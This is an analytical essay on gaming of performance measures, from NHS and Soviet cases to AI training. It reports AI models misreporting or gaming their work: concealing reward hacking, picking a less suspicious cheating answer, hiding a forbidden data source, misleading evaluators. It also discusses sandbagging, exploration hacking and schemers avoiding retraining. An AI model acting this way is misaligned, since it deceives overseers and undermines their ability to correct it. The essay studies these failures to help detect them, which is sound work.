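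The National Audit Office had reported the year before that nine trusts had "inappropriately" adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Three had been doing so for about three years or more. In some cases junior staff had followed established procedures that were wrong, while in others somebody appeared to have manipulated the figures on purpose. Four trusts identified the problem themselves, but the other five cases came to light only after outside pressure.

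Honest mistakes may favour the measured party if staff correct the unfavourable ones more often. Suppose an ambulance service attends 1,000 emergencies and reaches 700 of them within eight minutes. Its clerks wrongly record 50 late arrivals as on time and 50 punctual ones as late. These errors cancel out, so the service reports the correct figure of 70 per cent. A manager then asks the clerks to recheck only the calls recorded as late. They find and correct the 50 punctual arrivals, and the service now reports 75 per cent, although it still reached only 70 per cent of calls in time. Every correction was accurate, and nobody tried to deceive anyone. A computer program that queried only the calls recorded as late would have the same effect.

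One-sided checking does not explain everything inspectors found in real ambulance services. The Commission for Health Improvement found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The number of calls normally falls unevenly but gradually as response times get longer. With the corrections, it spiked at eight minutes, which Bevan and Hood take as a strong sign that somebody had reclassified times between eight and nine minutes.

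The punctual calls in the example would have been spread over the whole range below eight minutes when the clerks restored them. Rounding would produce a spike at every whole minute. A spike at eight alone suggests that the alterations depended on the target, and whoever made them, or wrote the rule for making them, very probably knew what it was. (Crews who really did arrive just in time would also crowd below the limit, but their records would be true.)

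Ambulance services could also report different results for the same work for less suspicious reasons. The rules did not make clear when the clock should start. The target covered only calls logged as life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls that services logged this way ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. A service could do well because its staff had always started the clock late, even if nobody had chosen to do so to improve the figures.

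In 2002–03, 139 of 158 acute hospital trusts officially saw 90 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed said they were seen in that time. In 2004–05 the official figure was 96 per cent and the survey figure 77 per cent. The comparison between years is rough because the earlier official figure is not a national average, but the gap seems to have stayed at around 20 points while the official results improved. Either a lasting difference in how hospitals and patients time a visit or a steady amount of manipulation would produce this pattern. The National Audit Office found weaknesses in how hospitals recorded the time, and some hospital computer systems were more than ten years old. The surveys are therefore good evidence that the official figures were too favourable, but weak evidence that anyone intended this.

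### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Sometimes the false data themselves contain evidence of intent. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for teachers and administrators in Chicago's elementary schools who had changed pupils' answers on standardised tests. They combined two signs. The first was a sharp rise in a class's scores one year followed by poor results the next, since pupils keep much of what they learn, whereas gains from altered answers disappear. The second was an unusual pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

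To see why identical runs of answers are suspicious, suppose a pupil has an even chance of giving a particular answer to each of six questions. The chance of giving all six is 1 in 64, so in a class of 25, usually no more than one pupil would do so. If 12 pupils do, chance is not a plausible explanation. But they may all have learned the same mistakes from the same teacher, which is one reason to check the scores too. If suspicious runs and suspicious scores each appear in 5 per cent of classes and are unrelated, only 0.25 per cent of classes should show both. A much larger overlap suggests a common cause.

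Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year, and that fairly small changes in incentives had a strong effect on it. In 2002 the school system let them check their method by retesting more than 100 classes. Scores fell sharply in the classes they suspected of cheating, while classes with large gains whose answers did not look suspicious kept those gains.

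A teacher cannot accidentally write the same six answers on 12 pupils' sheets. The NHS records are harder to interpret because a single wrong code or start time looks the same whether it came from habit, carelessness or intent.

### How selection can favour false reports

False reports can become more common without a strategist, even when nobody understands the score, because a ministry that rewards recorded results selects for recording habits as well as for good work. A hospital's recorded result is its true performance plus an error, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula, and recording habits are one source of that error. Suppose that hospitals treat 70 per cent of patients on time on average, and that recording habits add an error that averages zero. Suppose also that true performance and this error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The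 fifth of hospitals with the best recorded results will then have a recorded average of about 80 per cent but a true average of only 75. If the ministry copies their procedures everywhere, it will also copy the recording habits that account for the difference.

Half of the hospitals' apparent advantage comes from how they record. The ministry will have spread favourable recording methods as well as good treatment, although no hospital meant to make its results look better. Later rounds of selection could make this worse, because better treatment usually takes staff and money, while more favourable recording may cost nothing.

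A favourable change in recording need not even be false. New York published risk-adjusted death rates for surgical patients, and these rates fell. Goddard and colleagues cite an argument by Greene and Wintfeld that this may have been due more to fuller reporting of patients' risk factors than to better surgery. The usual calculation is

adjusted rate = (actual deaths / expected deaths) × overall average rate

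If a surgeon has 20 deaths and the patients' records imply 20 expected deaths, the surgeon's adjusted death rate equals the average. If staff record more of the patients' illnesses and the expected number rises to 25, the adjusted rate falls by a fifth with no change in deaths. The extra records may all be true, in which case the mistake is to compare the new rate with the old one. Massachusetts, which did not publish its data, had a similar improvement, so it may be that neither publication nor recording explains all of New York's improvement.

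Selection can also favour lucky measurements. In its April 2026 system card for the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a task in which the model had to make a program run faster. After it had finished improving the program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code. It noted a stable median time of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded one run of 7.473 microseconds as a "NEW BEST".

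That run was about two standard deviations faster than usual. If the timings follow a bell curve, a single run has about a 2 per cent chance of being that fast, but there is about a 97 per cent chance that at least one of 160 runs will be. A leaderboard that automatically keeps the fastest time would therefore overstate the program's speed even if no person or model involved understood why. In this case the model did understand, since it described the result in its notes as a "lucky measurement".

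### Convincing the people who give the scores

The training of AI models provides cases with fewer people in them. OpenAI researchers described an early one in *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They were training simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was closer to the desired behaviour. A reward model learned from these choices and supplied the training score. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the total predicted rewards for two clips, the method assumes that a person will choose the first with probability

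e^(*r*₁) / (e^(*r*₁) + e^(*r*₂))

One robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. If people cannot tell a real grasp from an apparent one, they will choose each about half the time, and the reward model will learn to give both the same reward. Moving the hand into the camera's line of sight is much easier than closing it around an object, so the robot is likely to do that first through random variation, and training then makes it more common.

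The video was in effect the robot's report on its work, and it made the work look better than it was. This process does not require the robot to represent a camera or a person watching, just as a clinic that tossed coins did not have to know what its indicator measured. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found something similar with written answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method from the robot experiment applied to text. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. After training, the models convinced people more often but did no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about long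 passages and 18 points for programming problems. If half of the answers were wrong both before and after training, a 24-point increase would raise the approval rate by 12 points with no improvement in accuracy.

Some of the trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and some wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the simple tests people were likely to try. Wen and colleagues had not asked for this behaviour. They also tried a method for detecting signs of deliberate deception in a model's internal workings. It worked on models that researchers had trained to mislead on purpose, but it did not work on these models. This is consistent with no one having intended the false answers, although the method may have missed a different kind of intent.

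This experiment is harder to interpret than the robot example because language models learn a great deal about people from their training text. It shows that a developer can get more misleading answers without asking for them, but the models may still have had some representation of their readers.

### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is also a report, because developers read it to see how the model did the work. Training can distort this reasoning if the grader can see it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

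The run was small and not part of any released model. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent during the run, while the frequency of terms to do with reward hacking fell by 61 per cent. That fall alone might have suggested that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

If the 26 per cent increase roughly matches the increase in the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61 per cent fall is much larger because it measures words rather than shortcuts, and presumably the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

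A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving out the words that reveal it. Giving up the shortcut may lower its task score and leaving out a few words won't, so gradient training will tend to remove the words, whether or not the model represents anyone who might read them. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the model to stop mentioning it.

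Google removed the pressure but not the model's knowledge of graders, so this is only a partial removal test. We do not know whether the model had any idea that someone was reading. But the developer did not intend to teach concealment, and training would have pushed even a model with no such idea toward it. A developer who assumed the reasoning was complete would still have been misled.

### A worse answer that looked less suspicious

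The Mythos system card also describes a case in which the model stated its reason. The model had to learn from one set of data and make predictions for another. It used administrator access to find the correct answers and the code that scored the task, and it built several unfairly accurate sets of predictions from them. The measure of accuracy was the mean squared error,

MSE = (1/*n*) × Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)²

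where *yᵢ* is a correct value, *ŷᵢ* is the prediction for it and *n* is the number of predictions. A perfect set has an error of zero.

The model compared three sets, with errors of almost zero, 0.89 and 3.71. It wrote that the first would "look suspicious if anyone checks" and that a human reviewer might flag it as cheating. It described the second as still very good but more reasonable. After reversing its choice several times, it submitted the second.

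The task was pass or fail, and the model had worked out that all three sets would pass. A process that keeps whatever raises the score would not favour an error of 0.89 over an error of zero, because both pass. The difference mattered only to a reader who might become suspicious, and the model's written reasoning mentions such a reader.

The choice could still have been a habit. If earlier training had penalised perfect answers, perhaps because a monitor treated them as evidence of cheating, blind selection could have taught the model to stop slightly short of perfection. Two findings in the card make this less likely. In two other test runs, the model altered the scoring system so that it always returned perfect scores, so it had no fixed habit of avoiding them. Anthropic also took records of misbehaviour, cut them off just before the bad action, and had versions of the model from before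 and after its later training stages continue them. Those stages increased cheating on tasks but slightly reduced deception and concealment. These results are averages over many situations, so they do not rule out a habit in this one.

Anthropic is cautious about the case. Another AI model picked out 20 records from a sample of 1,000 test records for a researcher to read, and only one case like this was found. If the tested model's written reasoning is trustworthy, its motive was to avoid suspicion of cheating rather than to appear less capable. A comment in the scoring code also described the exploit as an interesting capability to observe, which the tested model took as possible permission. Even so, Anthropic found the behaviour concerning and had not seen it in similar tests of earlier Claude models.

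In another episode, an accident led to a deliberate false report. Anthropic had told an earlier version of the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted that answer without revealing its source. It also gave a deliberately wide confidence interval (the range within which the true value probably lies), reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

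Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's internal activity for patterns associated with particular ideas. They found nothing worrying while the model was writing the search, which suggests that it made a genuine mistake. Patterns associated with cheating became active once the answer appeared, and patterns associated with avoiding suspicion were active while the model chose the interval. Anthropic did not observe this kind of cover-up in the final version.

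### The part that needs awareness

Changing what a model believes about its grader is a stronger test than reading its reasoning. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, and another on documents in which it rewards honesty. Each copy then had to either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to complete a programming task.

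A version from late in the run broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a version from earlier in the run, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version's dishonesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, so it was aware of the measurer. *why do models task game* (2026) found a similar result in another model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, whose gaming of tasks depended on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's capability.

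The table's second-to-last row therefore covers less than the usual idea of misrepresentation. Optimisation alone can produce reports that are false in the measured party's favour, provided that the process can affect the report as well as the work. Deliberate deception requires awareness by definition, and so does fitting a report to a reader's likely doubts before those doubts have had any consequences. Blind selection can lead to hospitals reporting believable figures if inspectors keep closing those whose figures are too good, but it cannot have this effect before the first inspection.

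## Gaming by holding back performance

Most of the failures on Smith's list raise the measured party's score or leave it unchanged, but gaming in his narrow sense usually lowers it, because the measured party holds back now to get easier terms later.

Bevan and Hood's wider definition covers three kinds of gaming well documented in the Soviet Union: ratchet effects, threshold effects and output distortions, in which managers meet targets at the expense of unmeasured work. Only ratchet effects involve holding back to get an easier target later. In a threshold effect, a provider lets its results slip towards a pass mark, and it would do so even if the mark never changed.

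The wide definition makes their evidence easy to misread. They conclude that a significant minority of providers gamed the system, from 7 to 33 per cent in the studies they quote. Those figures match the three trusts out of 41 that deliberately misreported waiting lists and the third of ambulance trusts that "corrected" their response times. The range therefore seems to describe misreporting, and does not show how many providers held back.

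### The ratchet effect

Suppose a clinic can perform up to 110 operations a year. Its first target is 100, and each later target equals the previous year's result. The manager gets a fixed bonus each year the clinic beats its target.

| Plan | Operations in years 1 to 5 | Total | Bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full capacity at once | 110, 110, 110, 110, 110 | 550 | 1 |
| Slow climb | 102, 104, 106, 108, 110 | 530 | 5 |
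| Good start, then a slide | 110, 100, 102, 104, 106 | 522 | 4 |

A clinic that works at full capacity from the start beats its target only once. One that increases its output slowly earns five bonuses while performing 20 fewer operations in total. Even a manager whose clinic has already performed 110 operations can start earning bonuses again by letting output fall for a year and then raising it slowly.

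A manager who counts only this year has no reason to hold back, because 102 and 110 operations earn the same bonus. Suppose the bonus is worth 100 and the manager also gets a credit of 1 for each operation above 100. Full capacity is then worth 110 this year and the slow climb 102, so the manager goes straight to 110. The short horizon that causes myopia therefore removes this failure, but only if it is very short. A manager who gives each year a tenth of the weight of the year before still holds back, because the slow climb is worth about 114 to them over the five years and full capacity about 111.

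Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the use of current results in setting future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. He modelled an enterprise that weighs today's reward against more ambitious targets later. A simple calculation shows how much a ratchet can weaken an incentive. Suppose the manager earns £1 for each operation above the target, and the controller moves the target a fraction *q* of the way towards the latest result each year. If each year's delay multiplies the value of a bonus by *γ*, and the manager expects to stay indefinitely, one extra operation this year is worth, in pounds,

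(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ* + *γq*)

This is the £1 earned now minus the bonuses lost in later years because targets rise. If *γ* is zero, the extra operation is worth the full £1. If *γ* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.5, it is worth 18 pence.

That calculation assumes the controller follows a fixed rule. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, thought it more realistic that a planner would change the terms after seeing results. In their model, a firm knows whether its productivity is high or low, but the planner does not. The planner sets the firm's pay for one year, observes its output, and then sets its pay for a second and final year.

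Suppose the planner pays £1 a unit, and producing *y* units costs an unproductive firm £*y*²/2 and a productive one £*y*²/4. The unproductive firm does best by producing one unit and the productive firm by producing two. The productive firm makes £2 − £1 = £1 if it produces two units, but only £1 − £0.25 = £0.75 if it produces one to pass as unproductive. Concealment therefore costs it 25 pence in the first year.

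In the second year, the planner charges a fixed fee equal to the profit it thinks the firm can make. It charges a firm it believes to be unproductive 50 pence, because that is what an unproductive firm would make. A productive firm that has deceived the planner can produce two units, make £1 and keep 50 pence of it. A firm that revealed its productivity in the first year pays a fee of £1 and keeps nothing. A fully convincing deception is worthwhile if the firm values next year's profit more than half as much as this year's.

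Freixas and colleagues prove the same thing more generally. The productive firm compares the immediate cost of concealing its capacity with the discounted gain, and reveals it if it discounts the future heavily enough. An unproductive firm never holds back, because the planner will leave it no profit in the second year whatever it does. No firm holds back in the second year, because no later decision depends on the result.

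### What managers did

Bhaskar notes in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that the ratchet effect was prominent in discussions of Soviet planning and also affects capitalist firms. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's 1958 remark that a wise Soviet director fulfils the plan by 105 per cent, "but never 125 per cent". They point out that this incentive to hold back applies to managers who expect to still be in their jobs when the next target takes effect.

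Goddard and colleagues interviewed NHS staff, who cited the efficiency index most often as an example of gaming. Interviewees said they would be reluctant to make large gains in one year because they would then have to deliver the same or more in the next. Many compared the process to chess, and some acknowledged that everyone involved knew about the gaming and acted accordingly.

One trust had started near the top of the efficiency tables and saw little chance of repeating its gains. Its medical director described "a plan of sliding down the table" so that the trust could get credit for improving later, much like the last plan in the clinic example. The director's account is good evidence of a stake in later decisions because it gives the motive, which a falling score alone would not show. But the director also said that the trust had begun to doubt whether working its staff harder was the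 right approach, so it might have eased off somewhat anyway.

The NHS's financial rules gave trusts a similar reason to do badly. Regional offices often bailed out trusts that missed their financial targets, so a trust could gain by overspending, provided it did not overspend by enough to attract attention. Interviewees at one trust said that a neighbouring trust had earned five-star ratings on the Patient's Charter targets by overspending and would not have to make up the deficit. The trust gains from a poor financial result because of how the controller responds, as it would under a ratcheting target.

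The evidence that GPs do badly in a baseline year to get a modest prescribing target is weaker. Goddard and Smith suggest that GPs may do this, but report no cases. Bevan and Hood cite a 2000 study by Goddard and others that found clear ratchet effects in NHS cost targets in the 1990s.

A higher target after a good result gives managers a reason to hold back only if it is harder to meet. *The Ratchet Effect* (2024) tests whether this happens, using nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019. Firms did raise targets after good performance, but managers who had done well found their next target less difficult than the previous one, presumably because their prospects had improved by more than the target had risen. The study therefore rejects the ratchet effect for these managers, and argues that earlier tests could detect one where none existed. If so, some of the older evidence may overstate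 how common holding back is.

The effect was stronger where firms could make credible long-term commitments, as we would expect if the problem arises because the controller can change the terms. Some NHS trusts had informally reached a similar arrangement, and said it had become easier to persuade health authorities to moderate their demands after a year of unusually high gains.

Laboratory experiments show that people hold back under some conditions. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects when workers had no alternative employer. Competition in the labour market nearly eliminated these effects, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. An employer who raises the requirements for a productive worker may lose that worker to a rival, which probably makes it safer for workers to reveal their ability.

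### Sandbagging in tests and in training

AI developers also act on test results, so an AI model could in principle benefit from doing poorly. For example, if a test shows that a model can help with dangerous biological work, the developer may add safeguards, retrain the model or decide not to release it. If these outcomes would conflict with the model's goals, it has a reason to sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability on the test.

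A model might also hold back during training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training material by trying different actions, so training cannot reinforce an approach that the model never tries. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking as an agent strategically altering what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome of training. This can be a way of sandbagging, but it does not always produce a low score. A model could score well while trying only those successful actions that fit its existing preferences, so that training leaves those preferences unchanged.

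Jang and colleagues say that exploration hacking requires five capacities, each of which presupposes the ones before it:

1. The model recognises that it is in training, that its attempts receive scores and that those scores will shape its future behaviour.
2. It tends to reason strategically, taking into account how its present actions affect later outcomes.
3. It can work out an effective plan for achieving its objectives.
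4. It acts on the plan, and does so consistently.
5. It keeps to the plan throughout training and succeeds in shaping the result.

The clinic manager who raises performance slowly needs roughly the first four. The fifth is a particular difficulty for an AI model, because training changes the model while it is carrying out the plan.

The paper's formal definition is looser than this list. It requires that the model almost never produces the behaviour the developer wants to reinforce on some of the training tasks, and that it can produce that behaviour, for instance when the request is worded slightly differently. A model that always writes programs in one familiar style and never tries a faster method it knows could meet both conditions, even if it did not know it was in training. The five capacities rule out such a case, but a developer who saw only that training had failed to bring out an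 ability could not tell this model from one that was deliberately holding back.

Jang and colleagues found that frontier models, the most capable ones available, can reason explicitly about holding back when they have enough information about their training, and do so less often when they have less. They identify the fourth capacity as the bottleneck, because many models reasoned about their training but did not then deliberately underperform. Developers have since released more capable models, so the bottleneck may have moved.

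Some models in the study underperformed for a different reason. They knowingly gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects to avoid providing harmful information, and did not mention training. This is sandbagging, because the model deliberately performs below its ability. But such a model may have no stake in what the developer does after the test, so a deliberately low score is not enough to identify gaming in Smith's sense.

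### Organisms that stopped copying themselves when tested

The managers and models above could all look ahead, at least to some extent, but computer programs with no foresight have also held back performance. Digital organisms are small programs that copy themselves inside a computer, sometimes with random changes, or mutations. Those that copy themselves faster leave more descendants.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with such programs, describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand frequent mutations. Some mutants could perform tasks that made them copy themselves faster, and he wanted to exclude this effect. He made the system pause at each mutation, measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and eliminate the mutant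 if it was faster than its parent.

Copying rates should have stopped improving, and at first they stayed constant, but then they began to rise again. Ofria discovered that every test used the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They appeared not to reproduce in the test, so the system let them live, and they then copied themselves quickly in the normal environment.

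An organism's code only had to run differently on certain inputs. Random mutation produced such code, and the organisms that had it left more descendants. They did not need to represent Ofria, the purpose of the test or the fate of fast mutants.

Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one, so that the inputs no longer revealed the test. This helped, but copying rates still improved, because some organisms now performed the tasks only part of the time. Suppose an organism performs them with probability *p*. It passes the test with probability 1 − *p* and then, on its first attempt in the normal environment, gains the extra speed with probability *p*. The chance of both is

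*p*(1 − *p*)

which is zero for an organism that always performs the tasks or never does, and reaches its maximum of one in four when *p* is a half. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and eliminating any organism, in real time, that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors.

The system eliminated fast mutants, so a low result was the winning result, and in that sense the organisms could be said to have sacrificed nothing. But their success also depended on what they could do after the test, which is why organisms that were slow only in the test took over. If passing had been all that mattered, organisms that were always slow would have done just as well. A manager who climbs slowly also produces a modest result because of what it makes possible later.

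Selection could favour the slow climb in the same way. Suppose that, out of habit, some managers always run their clinics at full capacity and others always add two operations a year, and that nobody in the clinics knows how the ministry sets targets. If the ministry replaces the managers who have earned the fewest bonuses over five years, the slow climbers will eventually replace the others. But this cannot happen until the ministry has begun to revise targets in response to results, whereas a manager with foresight can hold back in the first year of a new scheme.

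### Selection that reaches beyond the episode

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether selection can reward later effects that a learning program ignores. In one experiment, a very simple learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
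|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting adds 1/2 to the present reward but takes 1 from the next, so a learner that always defects gets −1/2 a round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating, like holding back, gives up something now for better terms later. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner only on the present reward, with a discount factor of zero, so they expected it to defect. With ordinary training of this kind, it almost always did.

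They then added an outer loop, population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner's training still ignored the next round, but in large populations the learners often cooperated. A learner that happened to cooperate would get better terms in later rounds, and the outer loop could then copy it because it scored higher.

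The longer period over which the outer loop compares learners only partly explains the cooperation, because some appeared even when it compared them after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and so already has the better terms. The managers with fixed habits illustrate this. In the second year, a slow climber performs 104 operations against a target of 102 and earns a bonus, while a manager at full capacity performs 110 against a target of 110 and does not. A ministry that looked only at that year's bonuses would still prefer the slow climber, because the targets reflect the previous year's performance.

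Carry-over can mislead even a learner without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, again with a discount factor of zero. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, so a discount factor of zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

To break the link, they moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that the benefit of its cooperation went to whichever learner came next. This reduced cooperation almost to its level without an outer loop, although with ten learners and a comparison after every round, cooperation still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time. The equivalent for the clinics would be to move each manager to a different clinic every year. A slow climber who took over a clinic that had been running at full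 capacity would inherit a target of 110 and gain nothing from having held back earlier.

The results were more mixed in a simulated news service, where each recommendation changed readers' interests and their loyalty to the service. Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop that selected recommendation programs by how accurately they predicted clicks. Accuracy improved sooner, but the readership also changed faster, and readers' interests changed more overall. The outer loop increased these changes only among programs that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Moving programs between environments did not work well here. The simulation assumes that recommendations change readers, so it cannot show how much they do in reality.

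Developers of larger AI models may create an outer loop without meaning to. A developer who trains several versions of a model and builds the next one from whichever did best over some months is selecting over a much longer period than a training episode. If one version's behaviour improves its own later scores, the developer may end up selecting for that behaviour even though gradient training did not. For chatbots, this remains only a possibility, because the learner in the cooperation experiment had a single adjustable number.

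The table's last row is therefore too strict. Holding back requires something that spans both the measurement and its consequences, but this can be either an agent's foresight or a selection process. Gradient training on separate episodes does not normally provide it. Such training can reinforce a habit of behaving differently under observation if the habit scores well, but it makes holding back less common when holding back lowers the score. If a model holds back anyway, the developer should look for an outer loop, an effect that carries over from one episode to the next, or planning by the model.

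## What the sorting predicts for trained AI models, and the tests so far

If the sorting is right, some failures should appear in every AI model that learns from an incomplete score, while others should depend on the model's beliefs and goals. Researchers can test this directly because they can change an AI model's beliefs about its grader, which they cannot do with a hospital manager's beliefs about the ministry.

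### Three predictions that could fail

Tunnel vision, suboptimisation, myopia and much measure fixation need only optimisation. They should therefore appear in any model that learns from an incomplete score, get worse as training optimises that score more strongly, and stay about the same whether or not the model believes anyone is watching. The prediction would be wrong if a developer trained a model hard on such a score and the unmeasured work did not get worse, even though it competed with the measured work for the same resources. It would also be wrong if the model usually stopped neglecting the unmeasured work once it believed that nobody was scoring it.

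Deliberate deception should change when the model's beliefs about its grader change. For example, a model that fakes results because it believes its grader rewards finished work should stop if it comes to believe the grader rewards honesty, even though the task is the same. If models deceived in the same way whatever they believed about their graders, awareness of the grader could not be guiding the deception.

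Holding back should also require a goal that extends beyond the current episode, provided there is no outer loop or carry-over between episodes, since either can have the same effect as such a goal. The prediction would be wrong if a model whose only goal was a high score in the current episode regularly gave up part of that score.

Comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour elsewhere is not enough to check these predictions, because the surface features of a test can trigger a habit. Ofria's digital organisms, which had no beliefs, stopped copying themselves when they received the test's inputs. A better experiment changes what the model believes about its grader and keeps the task the same.

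### Models that deceive but have no reason to underperform

A model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward, a point that Højmark and colleagues credit to Turner (2022). High scores are therefore not evidence that a model is aware of the measurer.

Models that do represent reward may pursue it for different reasons. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished models that seek reward within the episode from schemers, which do well in training as a means to gaining power later. Suppose a model can score 90 on a test of dangerous skills or deliberately score 60, and the developer will retrain it if it scores above 80. A model that seeks reward within the episode scores 90 because that is the higher score. A schemer also takes the retraining into account. If avoiding retraining is worth 50 points to it, a score of 90 is worth only 90 − 50 = 40, so it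 scores 60.

The model that seeks reward within the episode may still be dishonest. If its honest work would score 60 but it can reach 90 by inventing results that the grader will believe, it has a reason to invent them. It will misrepresent its work, but it won't hold back its performance unless it thinks the grader is rewarding a low result. This middle case is why deliberate misrepresentation and holding back belong at different levels.

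The two kinds of model can look the same throughout training. Both fit Højmark and colleagues' definition of a reward-seeker, because both adjust to what they believe the grader rewards. They differ once the grader can no longer affect anything the schemer cares about, because the schemer then has no reason to keep satisfying the grader.

### Failures in systems that know nothing of a grader

The clearest support for the prediction about optimisation alone comes from very simple systems. Best-of-*n* selection and Karwowski and colleagues' simulated agents can both do harm when optimisation is strong enough, although neither involves a model that responds to its grader.

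Larger models fit the prediction, but the evidence is less conclusive. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, all four pairs of models gamed their tasks more often after reasoning training, although some of the increase may reflect greater ability. At Google, an accidental penalty made a model mention its shortcuts less often, although nobody intended the model to hide them. But language models have learned something about graders from their training text, and no experiment has removed that knowledge and shown that the same model would still fail in the same way.

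In the benign cases that Majka and El-Mhamdi describe, the true result keeps improving as pressure increases. We should expect harm to grow steadily with pressure only where raising the score uses up something the unmeasured work needs, or where the largest errors in the score are very large.

### Two copies of a model with opposite beliefs

When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that aims to do what the developer wants behaves exactly like one that aims for the grader's approval, so more tests under that condition cannot tell them apart. The July 2026 study by Højmark and others at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, distinguishes them by making what the grader rewards conflict with what the developer wants.

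In the experiment with the honesty promise, the invented documents also described what OpenAI's leadership wants. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while the leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The promise was to avoid a certain file-editing tool, which both copies needed for their programming task. Whether each copy keeps the promise depends on what guides it.

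| What guides the model | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of finishing tasks | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise |
| A habit of honesty | Keeps the promise | Keeps the promise |
| The leadership's wishes | Keeps the promise | Breaks the promise |
| The grader's preferences | Breaks the promise | Keeps the promise |

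The late version of o3 broke 87 per cent of its promises under the first set of beliefs and 9 per cent under the second, which closely matches the bottom row. The early version broke 40 per cent and 24 per cent, leaning only slightly towards the grader.

Differences between percentages are hard to compare when some are close to 0 or 100, so for much of the study Højmark and colleagues use log-odds instead. If *p*₁ is the rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and *p*₂ is the rate when the grader opposes it, the gap is

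ln[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂)]

For the broken promise, this is about 4.2 for the late version and 0.75 for the early one, so the change of belief multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 68 late in training and about 2 early on.

The documents described two authorities because an earlier design with only one gave ambiguous results. A model that learns that its grader likes a style may reasonably infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. In one trial, a model that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a style, concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. The documents also never described how AI models behave, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

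Stating the grader's preference in the instructions would have been simpler than training the model on documents, but capable models may recognise such a statement as a test. One model identified the stated preference as a trap and followed the leadership's preference instead. Training on documents makes the belief about the grader part of the model's knowledge, so it is less likely to stand out as a trick.

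Højmark and colleagues tested whether the late version had simply become better at following any authority it had read about. They used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of tasks. Over four successive versions of o3, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, the leadership or European law. Its leanings changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two of the other authorities.

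They also checked the method on models whose loyalties they knew, because they had trained each one to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method identified the right authority in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

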